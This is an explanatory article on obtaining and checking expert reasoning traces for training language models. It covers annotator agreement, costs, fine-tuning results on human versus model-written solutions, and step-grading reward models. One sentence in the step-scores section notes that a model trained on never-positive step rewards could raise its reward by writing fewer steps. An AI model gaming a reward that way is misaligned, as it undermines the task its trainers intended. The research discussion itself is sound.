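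Recording the work as it happens gives better evidence that a contractor did the reasoning. A contractor can get a clean solution from a chatbot in seconds, but would find it harder to fake an hour of speech with sketches and corrections. A ten-minute conversation about the finished trace also helps, because someone who solved the problem can usually say what would change if one of the numbers were different. Neither method would catch deliberate sabotage. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst of a model's answers on purpose.

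### Checking the text

The basic check is double annotation, in which two people do the same work independently. For a trace, the second expert should solve the problem before reading the first expert's solution, then mark any step in that solution that is wrong or doesn't follow. The useful comparison is between the two solutions' intermediate results and decisions. Comparing only the final answers would repeat the gap in GSM8K's checks, and comparing the wording would be pointless because two sound solutions can be worded very differently.

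Raw agreement between checkers can mislead when most of the traces are good. Suppose two people each read 100 traces and mark 90 as sound. They agree on 85 sound traces and 5 flawed ones, so they agree 90% of the time. But two people who marked 90% as sound at random would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − E) / (1 − E)

where P is the observed agreement and E is the agreement expected by chance. Here κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If each checker had marked half of the traces as sound, the same 90% agreement would give 0.80. A low kappa often means that the checkers need clearer instructions about what counts as a flaw. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that they had only one analyst and so couldn't measure agreement at all. Agreement is also worthless as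 a check if both people consulted the same chatbot.

Experts' answers and reasoning need checking, even when the experts have good credentials. Humanity's Last Exam tests AI models with 2,500 very hard questions, each submitted by a specialist with an answer and a written rationale. In 2025 the research nonprofit FutureHouse audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions against the published literature and estimated that the evidence directly contradicted about 29% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the official answer was oganesson, an element that exists only as a few atoms made in laboratories and may not be a gas. The exam's organizers later estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in those fields. FutureHouse pointed out that the organizers had not required reviewers to verify a rationale fully if that would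 take more than five minutes.

The organizers probably made this worse by keeping questions that leading models got wrong, because a model will nearly always "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong official answers, and that a model solves 80% of the other 950. It fails 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so 21% of the questions it fails are faulty, compared with 5% of the original set. Any developer who picks problems for experts by looking for ones the model can't solve will have the same problem, so somebody should check the official answers before anyone writes a trace.

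### What a usable trace costs

Expert reasoning costs more than the writer's fee, because the traces have to be checked and some are rejected. A trace that takes an expert three hours costs $258 at Mercor's claimed average of $86 an hour. A second expert who spends an hour solving the problem and half an hour checking the steps adds $129, for a total of $387. If a fifth of the traces are unusable, each good one costs $387 / 0.8, or about $484. A thousand good traces would cost about $484,000, more than twice what DeepSeek reported for the reinforcement learning run that produced R1-Zero. The hours and the rejection rate are guesses, and the estimate leaves out the broker's fee.

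Interviewing takes far more time. Sullivan and colleagues cite an estimate of 30 to 35 hours of effort to capture one hour of focused expertise, and their own analysis took about 30 hours. The surgical framework allows three to six months for a full analysis. Carstens and Hallbeck, who studied training for inserting a catheter into a large vein, also describe the method as very time-consuming, including for the experts.

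Developers can't afford to interview experts about every trace, but they may not need to. Interviews on a few dozen problems would show which kinds of decisions experts in a field tend to leave out when they write down their reasoning. The developer could then ask everyone who writes the remaining traces short questions about those decisions, such as what they ruled out first and what would have changed their mind.

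## Training a model to imitate written solutions

The simplest way to use experts' written reasoning is to fine-tune a model on the unaltered text. A team at NVIDIA tried this in 2025 with solutions that skilled people had written carefully, but the model learned almost nothing from them.

### Fifty problems in four versions

In *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation*, Du, Kisačanin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, on volunteers' solutions to 50 problems from an online mathematics forum. Most of the problems were at the level of the AIME or the harder American olympiad. The volunteers were students, professors and engineers who had once competed in mathematics. The team then tested the model on 256 recent competition problems, with 64 attempts at each.

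For the first version, the team asked the volunteers to document their thinking in great detail and not to copy the style of reasoning models. The solutions averaged about 2,700 tokens, far longer than a textbook's. The second version added section headings that marked phases such as restating the problem, trying a straightforward approach, hitting an obstacle ("But wait..."), and trying something else. The third added a section on special cases and simplified versions of the problem, which teachers also use with students. The fourth rearranged the steps into an order in which somebody might discover them, because the team had noticed that people tend to work out a conclusion before they begin to write, then state it first and support it afterward.

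For comparison, the team had QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same Qwen family, attempt each of the 50 problems 512 times. For each problem, they kept one correct trace about as long as the human solutions.

| Training text | Examples | Single attempts correct (pass@1) | Most common answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, version 1 | 50 | 5.5% | 15.2% |
| Human, version 2 | 50 | 5.0% | 13.3% |
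| Human, version 3 | 50 | 3.9% | 10.9% |
| Human, version 4 | 50 | 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Version 4, AI-edited from instructions | 50 | 7.8% | 18.0% |
| Version 4, AI-edited from instructions and examples | 50 | 10.0% | 15.6% |
| Solutions by a model not trained for long reasoning | 4,953 | 11.5% | 14.5% |
| QwQ traces | 50 | 19.3% | 33.6% |

None of the three revisions beat the first version. Without any training, the base model scored 5.4% when the prompt contained 20 QwQ traces, about the same as it scored after fine-tuning on the volunteers' work. Fine-tuning on the same 20 QwQ traces brought it to 17.1%.

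Training on human solutions seems to have left the model able to find some answers, but not dependably. The last column shows that with version 1, the most common of its 64 answers was right on 15.2% of the problems, although only 5.5% of single attempts were. So on the problems where the most common answer was right, at most 36% of attempts could have been correct on average. The same limit is 57% for the model trained on QwQ traces.

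The QwQ traces had two advantages besides their style. The team could pick each one from hundreds of attempts, and a model related to the student had written them.

### The distribution gap

The fine-tuning loss depends on the probability the model assigns to each token of the training text. The distribution gap is the difference between how that text is written and how the model would be likely to write.

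Suppose a step in the pens problem takes ten tokens, and the model would phrase it as "divide the number of pens by 3". If the model gives each token of that wording a probability of 0.9, the step adds 10 × 0.105 = 1.05 to the loss. If an expert writes "bundle the pens in threes" instead, eight of the ten tokens might still have a probability of 0.9, while two unexpected ones have 0.01. The step then adds 8 × 0.105 + 2 × 4.605 = 10.05 to the loss, and the two unexpected tokens account for 92% of that.

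Training raises the model's score for each expert token by an amount proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01. If a ten-token solution has eight of the likely tokens and two of the unlikely ones, the two unlikely tokens receive 71% of the total increase. When those two tokens affect only the wording, little of the training goes toward the arithmetic.

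An unexpected token can also be part of the reasoning the developer wants the model to learn. If the model would not otherwise divide at this step, it assigns "/" a low probability, and training should push that probability up strongly. But the loss formula treats new ideas and unfamiliar phrasing the same way. With a few dozen traces, the model may mostly be learning to sound like the experts.

Partly learning an expert's style could itself make a model's solutions worse. During training, the model predicts each token from the expert's preceding text. When it later writes a solution, it continues its own text, which may resemble neither the expert's writing nor what the model wrote before this training.

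### Human solutions against model-written ones

In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) measured the gap on small models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on human solutions, on traces from the larger Gemma-2-27B that reached the right answer, and on traces from Gemma that reached a wrong one. In some runs they also had Gemma paraphrase the human solutions, keeping the same logical steps. They tested the models on competition problems (MATH), school arithmetic (GSM8K) and short Python programs (MBPP). The table gives the percentage solved.

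| Model and test | Human | Model, wrong answers | Model, right answers | Human, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, MATH | 17 | 19 | 23 | 20 |
| Gemma 9B, MATH | 30 | 32 | 34 | 37 |
| Llama 8B, MATH | 19 | 23 | 22 | – |
| Gemma 2B, GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 | – |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 39 | 59 | 58 | – |
| Gemma 2B, MBPP | 22 | 26 | 29 | 28 |
| Llama 8B, MBPP | 40 | 43 | 49 | 45 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MBPP | 28 | 45 | 47 | 46 |

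Training on human solutions gave the lowest score in every row, lower even than training on traces that all ended in a wrong answer. When Chandra and colleagues repeated the Gemma 2B run on MATH with five random seeds, the order held and the confidence intervals did not overlap. The table's scores are inflated for every method because they are the best test scores reached during training. Llama's average score on MATH was 15% with wrong-answer traces and 17% with human solutions, the reverse of their order in the table.

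Qwen 1.5B was also an exception on mathematics. It solved 53% of the MATH problems before any training, and no training text raised its score above 56%, which it reached with the human solutions.

Training on reasoning traces that end in a wrong answer can help because most of their steps may be sound. Chandra and colleagues read a very small sample of Gemma-2-27B's traces. They found only minor problems in six of the ten with wrong answers, and flawed reasoning in four of the ten with right answers. One problem asked how many ways a student can choose four courses under certain rules. A trace that counted the same three programs three times got 9, which happens to be correct. Another split the problem into the proper cases but miscounted two of them and got 15.

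At the start of training on MATH, Gemma 2B's average loss per token was 0.86 on the human solutions and 0.57 on the larger model's correct traces. These losses correspond to typical token probabilities of about 42% and 57%, so the human text was less familiar to Gemma. But familiarity alone does not make text useful for training. The starting loss was only 0.59 on deliberate nonsense from the larger model, with invented formulas in every step, yet training on it lowered Gemma's accuracy to 8%, from 12% with no training.

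Lower perplexity, meaning that the text is less surprising to the model, probably doesn't fully explain the paraphrasing result either. Rewriting the human solutions raised Gemma 9B's score from 30% to 37%, but the reported perplexity only fell from 3.996 to 3.873, equivalent to the typical token probability rising from 25.0% to 25.8%. The rewriting may also have made the solutions more uniform, or spelled out things the original writers had left implicit.

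Models don't always learn best from text most like their own. Gemma 2B reached 19% when trained on its own correct traces but 23% when trained on those of the 27B model. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports the opposite for its target model, which learned more from its own traces than from those of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that used different notation and step sizes. The two results are compatible if a model's own traces are useful only once it reasons fairly well.

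### No visible trial and error

Published solutions rarely show a failed attempt, so a model that imitates them gets little practice at recovering from one. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing failed attempts and recoveries from the training data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces by QwQ, each with exploratory thoughts followed by a tidy solution, then repeated the training on altered copies. Each step in a trace ended where QwQ backtracked, checked its work or otherwise changed direction. They averaged the models' scores over four sets of mathematics problems.

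| Change to the traces | Average score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7 |
| Unaltered traces | 66.3 |
| Only traces with wrong answers | 63.1 |
| Half of all digits replaced at random | 64.2 |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7 |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 |
| All steps deleted, leaving the tidy solution | 49.5 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other problems | 44.5 |

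A model trained on the polished solutions alone did worse than the same model without that training. In a separate run, training on short solutions from a public collection lowered the score on MATH-500 from 84.8 to 70.4.

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a reasoning trace matters more than its content. The model still answered well after training on traces with many arithmetic errors, as long as each step responded to the one before, but it did worse when good steps were put in the wrong order. After training on shuffled traces, over 92% of its responses opened with a word like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. These tests score only final answers, so they don't show that a model trained on bad arithmetic writes sound steps.

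This may explain why the headings in NVIDIA's second version didn't help. They added exploratory phrases to the solutions, but such phrases are neither sufficient nor necessary. When Du and colleagues removed the ten most common ones from the QwQ traces, the trained model still scored 18.7%. The volunteers' solutions were probably too much of a reconstruction, since even the fourth version only put the steps in an order somebody might have found them in. The experiment is therefore evidence against staged trial and error, but only weak evidence about the rough notes an expert makes while still stuck.

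### Missing steps

Perhaps the volunteers' solutions lacked steps that the model needed, since experts leave out steps without noticing. The solutions' length wasn't the problem, because the model still scored 19.7% when trained on a set of QwQ traces that averaged 2,421 tokens, shorter than any of the human versions.

A model can also learn from solutions with some parts missing. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 long model-written traces. Its average score over three tests was 73.5 with the full traces and 75.2 when the researchers cut a block out of the middle, removing about 20% of all tokens. Keeping only the beginnings gave 73.7 and only the ends 71.8. The gain from cutting the middle is small, but it recurred with other models and data. The middle of these traces contains a lot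 of repeated checking and detours, so leaving some of it out did little harm.

This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that deleting steps did damage, but they deleted steps throughout the exploratory part, whereas Hwang and colleagues removed one block and kept the setup of the problem and the approach to the answer. When Hwang and colleagues instead kept a random selection of steps, the score fell to 70.9. It fell to 60.1 when they had Claude compress the traces to the essentials, so tidying up an expert's notes may also make them worse for training.

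A gap in a written solution probably matters less if the model can fill it. A model can easily do without a repeated check, but a missing reason for switching approaches is harder to supply. NVIDIA's results don't rule out missing reasons like this. To test for them, a colleague could question the writers about each solution, and the developer could train one copy of the model on the original text and another on the text with the writers' answers added.

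### Mixed styles

Du and colleagues' partial explanation is that several people wrote the solutions, and each presented the reasoning differently. Fifty examples may be too few for a model to find what the solutions have in common, whereas a single model's traces all follow similar patterns.

The AI editing supports this to some extent. The team had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct revise version 4, telling it to keep the original text and insert checks and reflection. The editing also cut a lot of repetition, and with examples in the prompt, the average length fell from 3,171 tokens to 1,367. Accuracy on single attempts rose from 4.5% to 10.0%, roughly the level of a much larger model that wasn't trained for long reasoning (11.7%), but about half of what training on the QwQ traces achieved. Du and colleagues attribute the gain to more consistent structure. But using one model as the editor makes the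 text both more uniform and more like a language model's writing, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixed styles from that of the distribution gap. Chandra and colleagues' paraphrases have the same problem. Having one expert write all 50 solutions would separate the two effects.

A stranger experiment also points to consistency. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a maze, using traces from A*, a standard search algorithm. Each trace listed the squares the algorithm considered and their estimated costs. The researchers then swapped the traces between mazes, so that each maze kept its correct path but was paired with the trace of a search through an unrelated maze.

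With 500,000 training mazes, the model trained only on paths solved 10.0% of new mazes, compared with 79.9% for the model trained on correct traces and 83.3% for the model trained on swapped traces. On one unfamiliar type of maze, models trained on a different set scored 62.1% with correct traces and 95.4% with swapped ones. When the model trained on swapped traces produced a correct path, the trace before it was never a valid search.

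When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the traces in a smaller set of 50,000, accuracy fell and then rose as the share of swapped traces increased, so a mixture was worse than having all or none of them swapped. They take this as a sign that consistency helps a model more than correctness does.

The maze results show that a rise in accuracy after training on traces doesn't prove that the model has learned the reasoning in them. This doesn't mean an expert's reasoning could be about anything, because the models were trained only on mazes, every trace had exactly the same format, and the final path was always correct. Li and colleagues' model, which could already do mathematics, got worse when the steps came from other problems. The validity check is also strict, since one illegal move anywhere fails the whole trace.

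### Too little data

Training on 20 QwQ traces was enough to triple the accuracy of the prompted base model. If 50 human solutions were too few, that can only be because a model needs more examples to learn from human text than from QwQ traces.

Fine-tuning on model-written solutions has also worked better than fine-tuning on larger collections of human ones. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) had Google's PaLM 2 models write many solutions to problems from MATH, which has 7,500 human solutions, and to 2,342 programming problems. They kept the solutions that passed an automatic check, fine-tuned on those and repeated the process, much as in STaR. This worked better than fine-tuning on the human solutions in both subjects. Part of the advantage may come from quantity, because a model can supply several solutions per problem. But Chandra and colleagues used at most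 one per problem, and their 5,809 correct model traces still gave better results than the 7,500 human solutions. Human solutions did better in the earlier comparison with STaR on GSM8K, probably because STaR's model could solve so few of the problems.

An unfamiliar style may stop mattering if a model trains on enough text. In *Learning to Reason*, Shmidman, Fredman and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two 12-billion-parameter models on traces for 242,000 problems, written by either DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss. One of the models had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, so its loss on them was very low from the start. Its loss on the gpt-oss traces began much higher and fell gradually. Both versions of that model solved 83.3% of the 2025 AIME problems within eight attempts. That measure can hide differences in reliability, and both sets of traces came from models, but the result suggests that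 an unfamiliar style is only an early disadvantage when the dataset is large. Few buyers could afford a dataset of that size if experts wrote the traces.

Two well-known small datasets, s1 and LIMO, are evidence that a few traces from a strong reasoning model can greatly improve another model. Hwang and colleagues describe s1 as 1,000 problems chosen for difficulty, diversity and quality, each with a reasoning trace, and report that a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on it improved greatly at competition mathematics. Du and colleagues class both s1 and LIMO as distillation, so they provide little evidence that a thousand good examples of another kind, such as traces written by mathematicians, would work as well.

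So few examples can't teach much new mathematics. More likely, they get a model to reason longer and more carefully with what it already knows. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues got nearly the full benefit of such training while updating fewer than 5% of the model's parameters, and the QwQ traces that greatly improved Du and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model did nothing for the versions with 7 and 14 billion. A developer who buys expert traces usually wants to teach the model a method it doesn't have. These experiments hardly tested whether traces can do that, because they used problems that another model could already solve.

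### When to train on the text as it stands

Plain imitation is reasonable when a model is too weak at a task to produce usable attempts and no better model can supply them. It also suits large sets of traces in a consistent format, and cases where the goal is to teach the format, such as the layout of a laboratory report. The evidence is against imitation when the model is capable and the data is a few dozen solutions by different authors. Rewriting those solutions in a style closer to the model's own would probably work better, and so would using them to guide the model's own attempts at problems it can't yet solve. If the task has no answer key, people's explanations of their judgments may be worth training on for lack of an alternative.

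Training on human-written solutions can look much more effective than it is, depending on the comparison. Before training, Gemma 2B and Llama 8B solved 12% and 13% of the MATH problems. Fine-tuning on 7,500 human solutions raised this to 17% and 19%, but so did putting four worked examples in the prompt without any training.

A fair trial would therefore start by testing the model before fine-tuning, with a few expert traces in its prompt. The developer would then fine-tune separate copies on the expert traces, on paraphrases of them, on the model's own correct traces for the same problems, and, if available, on traces from a stronger model. Each copy should get a similar amount of text and several random seeds, and the developer should use problems outside the final test to decide when to stop training. The developer should also train a copy by rewarding only correct final answers, spending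 the same total as on the expert-trace copy, including the experts' pay. At the earlier estimate of $484 per usable trace, 50 traces cost about $24,000, so it makes sense to run this trial before ordering a thousand.

If the model already reasons at length, the developer should also check that it still does so after training. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) examines how small reasoning models stop writing out their reasoning when developers fine-tune them on answers without traces. Training on tidy expert solutions might have a milder version of this effect. In Li and colleagues' run with short solutions, the model's responses to AIME problems shrank from 825 tokens to 687, while the model trained on QwQ's long traces wrote almost 16,000.

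All the fine-tuning experiments on human solutions used models from 2024 or earlier, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. A stronger model may be better at learning a new idea from unfamiliar wording, but fewer of the ideas in experts' writing will be new to it. Before training, developers can look for new ideas by using the model to compute the probability of each passage in an expert's trace and having an expert read the least probable ones. If these contain mostly odd phrasing, a paraphrase will probably work better than the original. Any steps that the model never takes in its own attempts are worth keeping.

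## Having people grade each step

A model learns little from a few dozen human solutions, probably in part because people write so differently from it. Grading avoids this problem because the model writes the attempts and people only judge them. Developers then use the judgments to train a step grader.

### Collecting the grades

A model called the generator first attempts each problem several times. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's generator to put each step on its own line. They trained it only on correct solutions it had written, to teach it the format and not new mathematics.

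Annotators then read each attempt from the top and stop at the first wrong step. Suppose an attempt at the pens problem says 12 / 3 = 5 and then 5 × 2 = 10. The multiplication is right, but the result is useless. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that it is no longer clear what "correct" means after a first mistake. OpenAI's annotators marked a step positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was acceptable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. They saw the correct final answer but no reference solution. Seeing one might have biased them toward a particular method.

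Many people are poor at grading steps. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested 91 candidates on attempts where three of the researchers had agreed on the first mistake, and accepted 21. They later dropped four of the 21 for disagreeing too often with the others, which removed 21% of the labels. OpenAI accepted only annotators who agreed with its researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions, and kept mixing test questions into their work afterward.

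Both teams also tried having annotators write steps but gave it up. DeepMind asked for a corrected version of the wrong step, but annotators often stayed too close to the reference solution, even when the model had taken a different valid route. The researchers also had no easy way to measure whether two corrections agreed. OpenAI let annotators write the next step when all the model's suggestions were bad, but many of the resulting solutions made no progress or needed constant human help.

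### From grades to a score

A step grader is usually a language model that outputs, at the end of each step, the probability r that the step is correct. Only the ends of steps carry labels, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. With y = 1 for a correct step and y = 0 for a wrong one, training minimizes the sum over all labeled steps of

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

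In the attempt that computes 12 / 3 = 4 and then 4 × 2 = 6, the first step is correct and the second is wrong. If the grader scores them 0.9 and 0.3, its loss is −log 0.9 − log 0.7, or about 0.46. An answer grader would have the label 0 for both steps, because the final answer is wrong. Its loss for the same scores would be −log 0.1 − log 0.7, or about 2.66, of which about 2.30 comes from the high score on the correct first step.

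To compare whole solutions, developers have to combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply them, which gives the probability that every step is correct. Steps rated 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.34. A solution with three steps rated 0.8 scores 0.51 and ranks higher, because the one doubtful step in the first solution lowers its whole score.

Multiplying the step scores penalizes longer solutions. A solution with twenty steps rated 0.95 each scores only 0.36, while one with three steps rated 0.95, 0.95 and 0.5 scores 0.45. Using the lowest step score instead would reverse that order. The choice hardly mattered in OpenAI's tests, where the selected solution was correct 78.2% of the time with multiplication and 77.6% with the lowest score.

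The simplest use of these scores is to sample many attempts and keep the highest-scoring one. A developer can also withhold an answer when even the best score is low. By leaving 30% of problems unanswered, Uesato and colleagues cut the error rate on the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%.

The scores can also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the logarithm of each step's score as a possible reward. For the solution that scored 0.34, the three rewards are −0.05, −0.11 and −0.92, so the doubtful step receives most of the penalty. But these rewards are never positive, so the model can increase its total reward by writing fewer steps.

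### DeepMind's comparison

Uesato and colleagues ran the first broad comparison of answer-only reward and step supervision on a task in ordinary language. They used GSM8K and a 70-billion-parameter model. Their answer-only method was the STaR loop, starting from a prompt with five worked examples. The model wrote 96 attempts at each test problem, and a majority vote or a grader chose the final answer.

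| Training | Attempt chosen by | Wrong answers | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only reward | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
| Answer-only reward | Answer grader | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Human solutions | Answer grader | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
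| Human solutions, then answer-only reward | Answer grader | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
| Reward from answer grader | Answer grader | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions, then reward from step grader | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

Rewarding only final answers led to almost as few wrong answers as imitating human solutions (23.5% against 22.3%), and it needed only a few tokens of human input per problem instead of hundreds. The gap in reasoning was larger, and Uesato and colleagues emphasize that reinforcement learning on answers reduced trace error to 12.4% at best, while the method with step supervision at every stage reached 3.8%.

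That comparison omits an important result. Trace error was 3.7% when answer-only reward started from a model that had already imitated human solutions and an answer grader chose which attempt to use. The 12.4% applies to answer-only reward without human solutions. Even without them, training the model on the answer grader's scores, instead of on whether its answers were right, closed most of the gap. It brought trace error down to 5.5% with no human reasoning beyond the five examples in the prompt.

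The ranges in the table are wide because the lower end counts only errors that both raters found, while the upper end counts errors that either found. The ranges for 12.4% and 3.8% overlap. Raters agreed 87% of the time on whether a trace with a correct answer was sound, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.34. Wrong steps are harder to spot when the answer is right. The researchers would have accepted one of five randomly chosen traces that annotators had marked as flawed.

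The researchers trained the answer grader to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be right. To their surprise, its predictions matched people's step labels more often (85% of the time) than labels based on the final answer (77%). Part of the reason may be that an early step can't reveal a later mistake. In the pens attempt that ends in 6, nothing about 12 / 3 = 4 shows that a mistake is coming. But the pattern also held at the last step, when the grader had the whole attempt as input. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a model learns to recognize sound steps more easily than it learns to compute the answer internally. They warn that this may be true only of mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

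### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger base model (GPT-4) and harder problems (from MATH). They collected about 800,000 usable step labels on 75,000 solutions and released them as the PRM800K dataset. The generator produced 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems. The step grader's top-ranked solution had the right answer on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the answer grader's and 69.6% for a majority vote.

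The step grader's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. A larger pool contains more correct solutions, but also more wrong ones that a grader might score highly. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the answer grader got slightly worse as the pool grew. The step grader also did best on 234 questions from exams published after OpenAI had assembled GPT-4's training data. With 100 solutions per question, it picked a right answer 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the answer grader and 61.3% for the vote.

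This was not a controlled comparison. The answer grader had trained on about ten times as many solutions, sampled at random, while the step grader's were mostly wrong solutions that OpenAI had picked on purpose. To compare the two fairly, the team needed many more labels than it could afford to buy from people, so it had the large step grader label solutions for much smaller models. They trained small graders on identical solutions with different labels:

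- step labels from the large grader, up to the first mistake
- one label per solution, also from the large grader, which counted a solution as correct only if every step passed
- one label per solution from checking the final answer

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Whole-solution labels from the large grader came next, ahead of labels from checking only the final answer, probably because the grader rejected solutions that reached the right answer by luck. So step labels help partly by catching these solutions and partly by showing where a wrong solution fails.

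The small models also showed which solutions are most useful to label. Checking a solution with an obvious mistake reveals little, so OpenAI looked for "convincing" wrong solutions, which the current grader rated highly despite a wrong final answer. The grader must have missed at least one bad step in each. Labeling mostly these solutions was about 2.6 times as efficient as labeling random ones. As labels came in, the team also tried retraining the grader that chose the solutions, but this was unstable and brought no improvement.

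OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) describes the result as a "negative alignment tax", at least in mathematics. An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer method, and here the method OpenAI considered safer also performed better. But the experiments tested only how well a grader picks solutions. OpenAI deliberately left out reinforcement learning, so the 78.2% isn't evidence that step grades teach a model to reason better.

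### Why the two teams got different results

DeepMind found that step supervision barely changed the number of right answers, while OpenAI found a clear gain. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI attribute the difference mainly to the amount of step-labeled data. They had about 81 times as many step labels as DeepMind, which trained its step grader on 1,560 attempts and its answer grader on 96 attempts per problem. In OpenAI's small-scale runs, a little step supervision did about as well as a lot of answer supervision, and step supervision did better only as the number of step labels increased.

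The problems differed too. GSM8K solutions take only a few steps, and in theory checking steps helps more on longer problems. Among the papers' best-known figures, DeepMind's 23.5% and 22.3% compare ways of training the generator, while OpenAI's compare graders for a fixed generator. The closest match in DeepMind's table is between the two graders for the model trained on human solutions, which left 14.8% and 14.1% of answers wrong. That difference is in the same direction as OpenAI's, but it's only 0.7 percentage points.

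### Labels without people

Few research groups could pay for 800,000 labels. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with a model called a completer. To label a step, the completer takes the solution up to that step and finishes it several times. A "hard" label marks the step as good if any of the finished solutions reaches the known answer, while a "soft" label is the share that reach it.

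The labels agreed with people on 86% of 160 hand-checked steps from GSM8K, with a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations per step. More continuations made the hard labels worse, because a hard label counts a step as correct if any continuation succeeds. If the completer recovers from a wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% with four tries and 57% with eight. The 86% figure may be too high for the published training data as a whole, because that data came from a 7-billion-parameter completer with eight tries, and about 61% of the solutions were to MATH problems, which are harder.

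Even so, the resulting step grader was useful. When it was used to choose among 256 solutions from a 70-billion-parameter model, the chosen answers were correct on 44.5% of the MATH test problems, compared with 40.4% for an answer grader and 39.4% for a majority vote. Wang and colleagues also ran the test that OpenAI had left out, using the grader's scores as rewards to train a 7-billion-parameter model. This raised the model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while rewards from an answer grader raised it to 31.3%.

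In these tests the automatic labels also beat the human labels in PRM800K. Wang and colleagues suggest that this was because they had four times as much data, and because GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K while their grader had to judge solutions from other models. The second reason is another case of the distribution gap, and it implies that human grades of one model's mistakes may be less useful for training a grader to judge another model's.

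Sampling continuations for every step takes a lot of computing. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes a later method, OmegaPRM, which uses binary search because a grader needs only the location of the first mistake. OmegaPRM tests the middle of the solution first. If the completer can still reach the answer from there, the mistake must come later. For a 16-step solution, this takes about four tests instead of 16.

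### What the automatic labels measure

In the lucky trace, every continuation from 12 − 4 = 8 will probably give 8 as the answer, so the completer labels the step as correct. Catching flawed steps like this one was a large part of the reason for grading steps. The completer makes the opposite error, labeling a correct step as wrong, when it is too weak to finish a solution that has been right so far.

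Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, explain the fault in general terms. Sampled continuations estimate the chance of success from a given point, not whether the last step was correct. The team, from Alibaba's Qwen group, trained graders on labels from different sources and tested them on two tasks. In the first, ProcessBench, a grader has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none, and its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed and on sound solutions. In the second, it has to pick the best of eight solutions.

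| Source of step labels | Training examples | Finding the first error | Best of eight, right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Sampled continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Sampled continuations (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| No grader, majority vote | – | – | 66.2% |

Human labels were clearly best for finding errors, although there were fewer of them and they covered only MATH problems. They gave no advantage in picking solutions, and none of the four graders beat a majority vote. Being better at finding errors may not help a grader pick solutions, because picking is scored only on final answers. A grader that correctly rejects a solution with faulty reasoning but a right answer loses a point if it then picks one with a wrong answer.

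That makes picking a poor test of whether a grader checks reasoning. Zhang and colleagues tested graders on ProcessBench solutions that had right answers but wrong steps. The grader trained on Math-Shepherd data found the error in 3.8% of them, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 38.2%. Several published graders gave their lowest score to the final step in over 40% of solutions, which suggests that they had come to grade mostly the answer.

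The rule for combining step scores also has to match the labels the grader was trained on. Suppose a grader trained on sampled continuations rates three steps in a row at 0.6. All three scores estimate the chance of eventually reaching the answer, so multiplying them to get 0.22 makes no sense. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for such graders, while the product or the minimum worked better for graders trained on judgments of the steps.

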